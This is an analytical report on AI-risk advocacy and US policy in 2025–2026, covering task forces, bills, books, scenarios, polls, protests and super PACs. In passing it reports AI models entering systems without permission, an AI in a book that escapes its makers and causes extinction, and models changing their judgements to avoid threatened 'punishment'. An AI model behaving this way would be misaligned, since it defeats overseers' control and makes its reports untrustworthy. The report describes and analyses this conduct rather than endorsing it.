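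In early October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". The White House gave the force 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what part the government should play in overseeing it, so its report would be due around the end of January 2027. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds that the force will consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups as well as companies.

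The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes its aims, which are to prosecute people who misuse AI, such as foreign agents and fraudsters, and to advise on rules that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". These aims cover human misuse but not the risk that an AI system escapes control.

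The accord comes closer to that risk. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the administration met the companies on 3 December and set deadlines. By the end of 2026 each company is to have an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a plan for preventing its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as happened in the attack on Hugging Face. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for these controls, and an independent board committee should have met to review its compliance with the accord. But the companies write the standards themselves and face no legal penalty if they miss the deadlines.

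### Congress after September 2026

Members of Congress have responded with many proposals. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes more than a dozen, including four that deal directly with loss of control over AI.

| Bill | Main supporter | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte, Republican | require audits and incident reports, and let the government suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
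| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders, independent | ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new agency sets rules |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu, Democrat | require companies to be able to shut their systems down |
| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Ro Khanna, Democrat | ban models that can improve themselves until safeguards exist |

Sanders's bill, which he introduced with Representative Greg Casar, is the closest to what ControlAI wants. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that violators could face up to 20 years in prison and that several current employees of AI companies endorsed it. Senator Bernie Sanders's office says the bill also includes a "corporate death penalty." The definition of superintelligence could cause trouble because its criteria include the ability to speed up AI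 research and the ability to enter secure systems without permission, which existing AI agents have already done. Much would depend on whether a system had to meet every criterion or only some.

The November elections gave Democrats control of both houses from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House of Representatives. These majorities are too small to pass a strict law against Republican opposition. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats would need four Republican votes. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need two thirds of each house to override him, which means winning over 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

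A milder bill therefore has better prospects, and the FRONTIER Act already has supporters from both parties. But Lau and colleagues cite a report that the Democrat Lori Trahan is rewriting it with tougher rules, including audits of AI systems that help to build their successors, and may go ahead without its Republican sponsor, Obernolte. He had not agreed to her changes by the end of November, and losing his support could make the bill harder to pass.

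Democrats also disagree about who should write the law. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some future committee chairs were lobbying against one to protect their powers. More than two dozen representatives from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions.

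Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested that Democrats look for common ground with a plan the White House published in March. That plan covers children, electricity prices, copyright, censorship and education, so a compromise based on it could pass without mentioning loss of control over AI. Nat Purser, whose institute wants compulsory audits of AI developers, told the Associated Press in early December that she was more hopeful about federal rules than a year earlier. That same week, Sanders told the Senate that AI development should count as a national emergency. Lawmakers had still not agreed on the core of a bill or on whether it should override the laws states were already passing.

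## Books, scenarios, videos and public opinion

Few people get a private briefing on AI, so AI-risk communities also try to reach the general public. They have produced a bestselling book, a widely read story about the near future and many online videos that drew large audiences. But in October 2026, American voters were about as likely to say that AI could endanger humanity as they had been in August 2025, and far more of them wanted Congress to deal with living costs than with AI.

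### A book with a blunt message

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, came out in September 2025. They argue that training would leave a superintelligence with aims nobody chose, that it would have no reason to keep people alive, and that people would lose any fight with it. In their view, developers couldn't learn from their mistakes, because the first serious one would kill everyone. They therefore want an international ban. The middle of the book is a story about an AI called Sable that escapes from its makers and causes human extinction.

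The book was a change of approach for Yudkowsky. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that on April Fool's Day 2022 Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", since humanity wasn't going to solve the problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes the dispute over tone that continued with the book. Moderates think cautious language keeps them on good terms with universities, companies and governments. MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious language and might act if someone put the case plainly. Each side believes its own message and also thinks it is better publicity.

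Every chapter opens with a parable. In one, intelligent birds feel that a nest is right only if it holds a prime number of stones. They struggle to imagine a clever creature that doesn't care about this, much as people may assume that any clever machine would value human life. Readers can follow the story without knowing anything about AI. But because the story is invented, it shows only that a mind without human values is possible, not how likely a real AI is to turn out that way.

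The book became a New York Times bestseller. The actor Stephen Fry and Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, endorsed it. Neither is an AI expert, so their praise is better evidence that the book reached beyond the usual readers than that its argument is sound.

Reviewers disagreed about whether *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains its case well. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found it more accessible than Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier writing but less coherent, with unexplained premises and examples that don't quite make sense. Transformer's *Book Review* said it ought to be a wake-up call but called it a chore to read. Even a sympathetic reader, in *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had hoped for a detailed account of how modern AI works and didn't get one. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* said the only question that mattered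 was whether the central claim was correct.

Readers who knew less about AI risk may have got more from the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* says the book mostly provides the simple, clear version of Yudkowsky's argument that its reviewer had wanted. That argument had been spread over more than a million words of blog posts. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* notes that forum users were wondering how outsiders were reacting. Both reviewers already knew the communities' blogs, though, so their reviews don't show how complete strangers reacted.

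An experiment moved one reviewer towards the book's argument, though the reviewer still had a low opinion of its prose. According to Changing Lanes' *Book Review*, AI models judged some work positively about 74 per cent of the time, but judged the same work positively only 3 per cent of the time when their instructions said that positive judgements would lead to "punishment". The reviewer concluded that the models were choosing their answers by the expected consequences, but they may have taken the threat as a hint about which answer to give.

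No one seems to have surveyed the book's readers before and after they read it. The closest evidence comes from Soares's Harvard talk about the book, where the audience was already worried about AI.

### A story with dates

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published online in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which trains AI systems to do AI research. Each system helps build the next, and OpenBrain has a superintelligence by the end of 2027. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the United States and China keep racing and AI kills almost everyone. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and humans stay in control.

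A reader can check whether a model reached a certain test score by June, but not a statement such as "AI may soon become dangerous". In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on a podcast about AI safety research, Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific future is useful even if that future is unlikely. The scenario's dates roughly matched Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing.

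JD Vance, the US vice-president, said in May 2025 that he had read the scenario. 80,000 Hours then turned it into a video that drew millions of views.

Kokotajlo's reputation helped *AI 2027*. Scott Alexander, another co-author, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that in 2021 Kokotajlo had forecast the next five years of AI and "got it all right". He immediately admitted that this wasn't literally true. For example, Kokotajlo had expected American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022. Many people make forecasts, though, and the public tends to hear only about those whose forecasts came true.

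### Why detail feels convincing

Adding an event to a story can never make it more probable, because the chances of the events multiply, like those of the steps in the argument for extinction. A scenario of twelve events, each 80 per cent likely once the earlier ones have happened, has about a 7 per cent chance of happening in full (0.8¹²).

People often judge a detailed scenario more likely than a general one, although adding details cannot make it more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group gave the higher estimate, about 0.5 per cent compared with 0.1 per cent, although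 the first question covered every possible cause of a suspension, including an invasion. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, and the forecasters seem to have judged how well the story held together.

*AI 2027* gives reasons for the events in its scenario throughout. OpenBrain, its fictional AI company, keeps up its pace because a Chinese rival is close behind, and it trusts its AI because the tests look good. A reader who finds each event plausible can easily conclude that the whole sequence is likely.

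Sceptics can make the reverse mistake of dismissing a scenario's ending because the story leading to it is improbable. Ten stories that end in catastrophe, each with a 2 per cent chance, would add up to a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe if no two could happen together. To judge the danger, readers have to estimate the chance of catastrophe by every route, and a single story helps little with that.

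### How the predictions turned out

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the speed it had predicted.

| Subject | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
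| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's head start over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

At that speed, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Lifland himself didn't expect AI to automate coding fully until the early 2030s.

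The 65 per cent depends on choices the group made. Seven of the 15 measurable predictions concerned computing power, which mostly grew on schedule, so the group averaged by category to stop them from dominating. A plain average of all 15 gives 75 per cent. The length of coding task that AI could complete grew at 104 per cent of the expected speed by one of the group's curves and 66 per cent by another. The curves differ because the one originally published contained an error. AI's contribution to research scored very badly, but one of the scenario's authors said in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping when the story began.

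The group also judged that most of its descriptive predictions, which are easier to meet, were on schedule. It admitted that one passage, about how companies train models to follow written rules, was already true when it was published. A reader complained that the group had praised a forecast of "frequent" model updates without defining "frequent".

The grades are fairly good evidence that Kokotajlo's group understands how fast the industry is moving, but they don't test the part of the story in which AI turns against people. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes seriously wrong.

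Critics can make forecasts too. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) said the scenario was far off and predicted that nothing particularly scary would happen by the end of 2027. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 probably counts against that prediction, though "scary" is open to interpretation.

### What a minute of video costs

Donors now pay people to make videos about AI risk. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for people who make content for YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. The fellowship's co-founder, Akshyae Singh, says his parents can understand the danger when someone explains it in ordinary language. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* advertises a three-month paid programme for 20 people and says each dollar spent on such videos buys about 120 minutes of viewing.

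The most detailed estimates of what video channels achieve per dollar come from Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”* (GiveWell compares charities). For each channel, they calculated the minutes people spent watching from the number of views, the length of the videos and the share of each video watched. They adjusted this figure by multiplying it by three ratings, for how valuable the audience was, how well the video conveyed its message and how much they themselves agreed with that message. They then divided by the cost, including unpaid work. Good channels came out at 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar.

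Advertising looks worse than the channels. Abramovitch and Chen calculated that a dollar spent on YouTube promotion or a Super Bowl commercial buys about eight minutes of attention, before the cost of making the advertisement. But the channels' figures are adjusted by the ratings, while the advertising figure is mostly unadjusted. Robert Miles, one of the first people to make YouTube videos about AI safety, had an estimated 31.6 million minutes of viewing for about $1 million, or 32 minutes per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen rated one of his viewers as worth 12 average people, which alone raises his figure to about 380 minutes per dollar.

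They rated his audience so highly because, when they asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, everyone thought of Miles first, and three people said they worked in the field because of him. This is some evidence that his videos bring in recruits, but people who watched and lost interest were unlikely to be in the sample.

The data were uncertain too. One creator said his short videos should have scored 389 instead of 18, because Abramovitch and Chen had undercounted his viewing time tenfold and included weeks before his grant began in his costs. Abramovitch defended counting the unpaid weeks, arguing that people could otherwise look efficient by not paying themselves. The creator also said that viewers watched on average only 12 per cent of his most popular podcasts, while the estimates had assumed 33 per cent where no better figure was available.

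Even with better data, viewing time wouldn't measure persuasion. People may watch a video because they already agree with it, or watch to the end and reject it. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, a reply to Abramovitch and Chen, argues that viewing time is the wrong measure if the aim is to make people act.

A video can have more viewing time than another and still lead to fewer letters to politicians. Suppose two videos cost the same. The first gets 200,000 viewers for six minutes each, and one in 1,000 writes to a politician. The second gets 20,000 viewers for 15 minutes each, and one in 50 writes. The first has four times the viewing time (1.2 million minutes compared with 300,000), but the second leads to twice as many letters (400 compared with 200). Georgiadis found in surveys that videos had a larger effect than articles, but did not count letters.

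### How many Americans fear extinction

Polls from the weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation seem to conflict on how many Americans fear AI, largely because the pollsters asked different questions. Politico's poll, summarised in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), offered several levels of risk. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured concern, while Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports whether people thought a disaster was possible. ABC News and The Washington Post asked about several risks of AI, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives the share who called each one high. The table adds the YouGov survey from a year earlier and paraphrases the questions.

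| Sponsor or pollster | Sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 1,770 adults, October 2025 | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% at least somewhat likely |
| Politico, with Public First | 2,064 adults, 13–15 September 2026 | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University | 1,202 adults, 24–27 September 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
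| Reuters, with Ipsos | 3,526 registered voters, six days to 5 October 2026 | Could AI get out of control and risk the future of humankind? | 62% yes |
| ABC News and The Washington Post, with Ipsos | adults, October 2026 | How high is the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI? | 33% high |

The results are more consistent than they first appear. In Politico's poll, 37 per cent chose one of the two highest levels, close to ABC's 33 per cent. Adding those who chose "moderate" brings the total to 63 per cent, close to the Reuters figure. About a third of Americans therefore seem to think the danger is serious, and roughly another quarter seem to think it is real but smaller. Campaigners who quote 73 per cent and sceptics who quote 33 per cent can both be reporting a poll accurately.

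Some of these people have dangers other than rogue AI in mind. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own. In ABC's poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems and 65 per cent saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, about twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction.

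Most Americans also want slower progress. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64 per cent held that view in an AP-NORC poll, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found more support for slowing AI down than for stopping it. People elsewhere may feel differently. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) found that optimism about AI outweighed concern across 37 countries, though worry was high in the West.

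### Agreement without priority

AI is a lower priority for voters than these worries might suggest. National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war* describes an AP-NORC poll taken before the November 2026 elections, in which about four in ten registered voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for Congress. About eight in ten said the same about living costs, and about seven in ten about ending the war with Iran. People could choose several priorities, so even those who chose AI laws may not have cared much about them.

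AI does worse when people have to name an issue themselves. UA.News' *Emerson ranked war with Iran first among voting factors* reports that when the Pew Research Center asked voters an open question, government ethics came second to the economy, although only 9 per cent named it. No more than about 9 per cent can therefore have named AI. AI regulation did better in a September poll by Emerson College, coming just after immigration and petrol prices. The economy came first in two large pre-election surveys, reported in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) and *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026).

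These polls can't show how much salience rose in September 2026, because none of them includes earlier results for the same question. They also don't show why people wanted AI laws. Some may fear extinction, but in the Reuters poll 84 per cent of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers.

### Whether outreach changed opinion

The best comparison over time suggests that beliefs changed little. Reuters found roughly the same share of voters worried about humankind's future in August 2025 as in October 2026. The book, many of the videos, the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation all came in between. Quinnipiac also got almost the same result in late September as in March when it asked whether AI would do more harm than good in daily life. Some people may have become more certain or more frightened, but a yes-or-no question would not show that.

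Outreach may have helped make agreement so high before August 2025, but films, chatbots and news reports may have too, and no poll separates their effects. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 per cent of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. People can develop that worry at work without ever hearing an argument about extinction.

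National polls could hardly detect the direct effect of a book. If half a million American adults read Yudkowsky and Soares's book and a fifth of them changed their minds, that would be 100,000 people, or about 0.04 per cent of adults. A book can have more influence through a few powerful readers. Transformer reports that Bernie Sanders met Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI's offices in February 2026, seven months before he announced his bill to ban superintelligence. The meeting may have influenced him, although he had long campaigned against the power of billionaires and might have reached a similar position without it.

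Campaigners could measure a video's effect by promoting it in a random half of 40 similar cities. A month later, they could ask people in all 40 whether AI might end humanity and, separately, what they most wanted Congress to do. A new incident or a wave of layoffs would affect both halves about equally, so a clear difference would be good evidence that the video had worked.

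## Protest, coalitions and electoral politics

Many Americans worry about AI, but few do anything about it. Activists have tried to change this with marches, blockades and hunger strikes, and campaigners have looked for allies among people who care more about jobs, children or data centres than about extinction. In the 2026 elections, two rival donor networks spent more than $110 million between them on congressional races. AI mattered to many voters that year, but mostly because of data centres and the power of technology companies.

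### PauseAI and Stop AI

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in 2023. The group wants governments to agree to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems until developers can make them safe. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through PauseAI, but they wanted to use civil disobedience, which the group doesn't allow. They went on to help found Stop AI, as Morgan (2026) describes in the magazine UnHerd.

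| | PauseAI | Stop AI |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | an international pause until advanced AI is safe | a permanent international ban on AGI and superintelligence |
| Tactics | legal demonstrations, leaflets, letters to politicians | blocking office entrances, chaining doors shut |
| Civil disobedience | forbidden | the main method, as long as it is non-violent |

Someone who thinks that a safe superintelligence is possible and that it would do a lot of good could support PauseAI but would have little reason to support Stop AI.

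Stop AI also uses the courts to get attention. In November 2025 an investigator working for its members' public defender walked on stage during a talk by Sam Altman and handed him a subpoena. The members faced trial for blocking OpenAI's front door, and the group said the trial would be the first time a jury of ordinary people heard about the extinction threat from AI.

The group's banners used to read "AI Will Kill Us All". Members elected Matthew Hall as leader in late 2025, and he began to broaden the group's message beyond extinction because he thought people who are too scared "just kind of shut down". Kirchner stormed out of a planning meeting that November, apparently unhappy with the change.

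### Hunger strikes and a march

On 1 September 2025 Reichstadter, who had left Stop AI the month before, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. He wanted the company to stop trying to build AGI. A few days later Michaël Trazzi, a film-maker and former AI researcher, began another outside Google DeepMind in London. Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge covered the protests, but neither company responded. Reichstadter ended his strike after 30 days on vitamins and electrolytes.

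The hardship of a month without food is evidence that Reichstadter was sincere, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because he had also gone two weeks without food over climate change and spent 28 hours on top of a bridge to protest against a Supreme Court ruling on abortion. Nobody seems to have measured whether the strikes changed public opinion. Reichstadter told Morgan that he didn't necessarily need to reach everybody, only enough people who were willing to push back. By that standard he had some success, because Trazzi copied him and then organised a larger protest.

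The Stop the AI Race protest took place in San Francisco on a Saturday in March 2026. Transformer put the turnout at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. Two hundred people would be about one in 4,000 of the city's residents. Nate Soares and Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, gave speeches. Some coverage used AI-generated pictures of a dense crowd around a "SAVE OUR JOBS" banner, while the real signs included one with the wish that the companies' computer chips would shatter.

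The protesters wanted the heads of AI companies to promise to pause if everyone else did. A company could agree to this without falling behind, since it would have to stop only when its rivals did. But a conditional demand is hard to turn into a slogan, and Transformer doubted that such demands could draw a large crowd.

### The radical flank effect

A movement's extreme wing can change how people see its moderate wing. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect. It is positive if the moderates look reasonable by comparison, and negative if outsiders blame the moderates for what the extremists do.

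In two online experiments published in 2022, with 2,772 Americans in total, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. Participants read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement. Its description stayed the same, while the researchers varied what people read about a more radical group. People supported the moderates more when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, but a radical agenda alone didn't have this effect. The radical tactics made the moderates seem less extreme, so participants identified with them more.

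A real protest provides some similar evidence. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 British people before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted London's ring motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. This was not an experiment, so something else could have caused both changes.

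Stop AI's blockades might therefore help PauseAI, but only if people can tell the two groups apart. Participants in the experiments read about both kinds of group at once, whereas someone who sees a headline about "AI doomers" chaining a door shut may never learn that PauseAI forbids it. People could also come to support PauseAI without wanting a pause.

The message tests by AI Impacts, the Seismic Foundation and others don't show whether the effect applies to AI, because they varied what people read about the technology, not about activists. Researchers could test this by describing PauseAI to everyone, telling a random third about a blockade by Stop AI and another third about an arson attack by a stranger, and then asking all participants separately for their views on PauseAI and on a pause in AI development.

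### The attack on Sam Altman's house

Prosecutors say that in the early hours of 10 April 2026, Daniel Moreno-Gama threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco and set fire to an outside gate. He was 20 and lived near Houston, where he worked part-time at a pizzeria and attended a community college. *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home held without bail* (Gold, 2026) reports the FBI's allegation that he then went to OpenAI's offices, tried to break down the doors with a chair and threatened to kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and say he was carrying more incendiary materials and a document calling for the killing of AI executives and their investors. Nobody was hurt.

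California prosecutors charged the man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home with attempted arson and the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard. These charges carry sentences from 19 years to life. He pleaded not guilty to them in May, according to Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). Federal prosecutors added charges over an unregistered firearm and the destruction of property with explosives.

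His public defender, Diamond Ward, says that he was having a mental health crisis, had no desire to harm anyone and committed "a property crime, at best". Her public statements dispute his intentions more than the events. On 8 July, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which allows some defendants to get treatment instead of a trial (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). Ward said the defence was not seeking diversion for the time being. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial. At the time of the July hearing, prosecutors had not proved any of the charges.

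PauseAI says that Moreno-Gama had no role in the group. He had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages there. According to PauseAI, as reported in Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), none explicitly called for violence, though one had been flagged as "ambiguous". He used the name "Butlerian Jihadist", after a fictional war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. PauseAI condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment", and the head of the Future of Life Institute made a similar statement. Many social media users outside these groups joked about the attack or praised it.

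### Did the rhetoric contribute?

Authorities say Moreno-Gama's writings warned of "impending extinction", so he had apparently taken up the communities' central claim. People dispute whether the way some in the communities express that claim makes violence more likely. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME in 2023 that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban. He was writing about states enforcing a treaty, but a reader who thinks every government has failed might not care about the distinction between that and violence by individuals.

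Some organisations also worry about language. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with the video producer John Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him to run its public engagement. Clips had surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to walk to the laboratories and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut the companies down.

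Transformer blames the attack more on the lack of a political outlet than on the warnings. It suggests that the violence may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a movement in which frightened people could do something useful. It notes that climate activists have warned of disaster for decades without the violence one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because few climate activists say that a handful of named executives may kill everyone within ten years.

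The suspect had also found a small outlet. He had joined a peaceful group's server, and Ward says he publicly advocated peaceful measures against AI. If she is right that he was suffering from acute psychosis, AI-risk writing might explain his choice of target better than his decision to attack.

People have also turned violent over AI for reasons other than fear of extinction. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who reports on Silicon Valley, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that someone had shot at the home of a politician who had backed a data centre. Sun thinks factory automation caused less violence in the twentieth century because unions could bargain over it, whereas most office workers today have nobody to bargain for them.

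Surveys can't settle whether rhetoric contributes to violence, because attacks are so rare. If a warning reached 50 million people and made one in 10 million of them violent, it would produce five attackers, but a survey of a few thousand people would almost certainly miss all five.

### What possible allies want

Sun told Qureshi that the coalition against AI includes labour unions, social conservatives, environmentalists and people who want to protect states' right to make their own laws. Parents worried about chatbots are another possible ally. The table gives an example policy that might satisfy each group.

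| Group | Main concern | Policy that might satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | lost jobs | a say in automation and a share of the profits |
| Religious and social conservatives | AI companions that replace family life | strict limits on companion chatbots |
| Parents | harm to children | age limits and legal liability |
| Opponents of data centres | electricity bills and the local environment | a ban on building nearby |
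| Defenders of states' rights | federal law that overrides state law | freedom for states to regulate AI |
| Extinction-focused groups | loss of control over AI | a halt to superintelligence, or strict licensing |

A government could satisfy the first five groups without doing anything to stop a company from building a superintelligence. For example, a town can keep a data centre out, but the company may build it somewhere else. Still, enough local bans could make computing power scarcer and slow AI development, whatever the residents' reasons.

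### Changing the message for the audience

Humans First, a political advocacy group, starts with what people already dislike about AI. Alex McCoy, who runs its outreach to the left, told Transformer that rich technologists' talk of extinction won't bring hundreds of people to a protest, but concerns about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres might. He calls these concerns "symptoms" of a deeper problem, which is that unaccountable billionaires are gathering enormous power. He says people who worry about the symptoms can still believe that rogue AI is a risk.

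Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor who thinks extinction from AI is more likely than not, tried something similar on the right. In September 2025 he spoke in Washington at the National Conservatism conference, which had about 1,200 registered attendees, including staff from the Trump administration. He began with extinction but spent most of the talk on what superintelligence would do even if everyone survived. He said it would ruin education, work, marriage and religion, and called it a false god. He compared AI systems to immigrants who would take people's jobs without assimilating. He wanted a worldwide halt, and a campaign to treat anyone who builds superintelligence as a traitor to their country and their species.

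Miller says he got good questions and interest from conservative media, but nobody surveyed the audience. One effective altruist thought it manipulative for Miller to talk as if he shared his listeners' fear of atheism and genetic engineering. Miller replied that he is now agnostic and has no objection to gradual genetic selection for health, but thinks hostility to religion has made AI-risk communities bad at reaching believers.

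A message that suits one audience can drive away another. A union with many immigrant members may not want to join a campaign that compares AI to immigration, and anyone can watch the talk online. García Martínez therefore tells campaigners to say the same thing to every party. Calling developers traitors is also closer than a dry estimate of risk to the language that worried critics after the attack on Altman's house.

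### A broad alliance or a narrow one

Supporters of a broad alliance point out that companies have far more money than campaigners but depend on customers, workers, investors and voters, whom safety researchers can't mobilise alone. McCoy warns that Congress will pass some kind of AI law anyway, and that groups which stay out of politics will have no influence over it. Sherman, whose own main concern is extinction, says campaigners "have to take side roads". An alliance might also bring in more women. Few work in AI safety, although a 2025 report by the Seismic Foundation found women more than twice as concerned about AI as men.

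The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a movement which takes up everyone's complaints will drop extinction, the concern that made safety advocates want a movement. If a bill's sponsors have to cut one part to win the last few votes, they will probably cut the part that fewest of their supporters would miss, and extinction came last of the six themes in the Seismic Foundation's message survey. Leicht also thinks the communities' best assets are their credibility as experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could destroy both.

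Politicians' behaviour offers some evidence for each side. Representative Greg Casar, who joined Bernie Sanders in introducing the bill to ban superintelligence, said after the November elections that Democrats must protect Americans' "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires". His bill shows that a politician can campaign on jobs and billionaires and still propose a halt. Representative Valerie Foushee, who was re-elected with help from donors worried about AI safety, promised instead to regulate chatbots and set federal standards for generative AI. Those plans may be useful, but they don't include a halt.

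Sun thinks a broad movement could waste effort on the wrong targets, but also that popular anger and carefully written policy can coexist. That seems plausible if the people who write the bills know which parts they won't give up.

### Two rival super PACs

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections, as long as it doesn't give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Two networks of these committees fought over AI in 2026. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports their spending and results.

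| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | light federal regulation | stricter regulation |
| Backers | investors including Marc Andreessen, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic, Dario Amodei and other supporters of AI safety |
| Spending | at least $54 million | more than $63 million, by its own figures |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |

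Both networks get most of their money from people in technology, and both promote AI. Public First's ties to Anthropic give critics another reason to suspect that the company wants rules that suit it. The sums were small compared with the $445 million or more that Elon Musk spent on the elections.

Leading the Future's 85 per cent success rate is a poor measure of its influence, because it backed many candidates who were almost certain to win. If 40 of its 48 candidates had been in safe seats, 41 could have won even if only one of the eight in close races did.

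Leading the Future had its biggest success in June, in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. It spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, and he lost although Public First spent $15 million to help him. The victory may have hurt the network more than it helped. It mobilised supporters of AI safety, and so many OpenAI employees objected that Brockman cancelled a planned donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, also distanced himself from it.

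The networks then became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) links this change to a backlash in both parties. By Sledge's figures, as reported in HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), the two networks put $50.7 million into primaries but only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

AI super PACs spent more on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, than on any other general-election candidate, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Leading the Future and a closely linked committee spent more than $4 million on her, but she lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted cryptocurrency and AI money together and found that the side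 the super PACs backed had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning. The crypto industry's main super PAC spent far more than either AI network, so White's total is weak evidence about AI money in particular.

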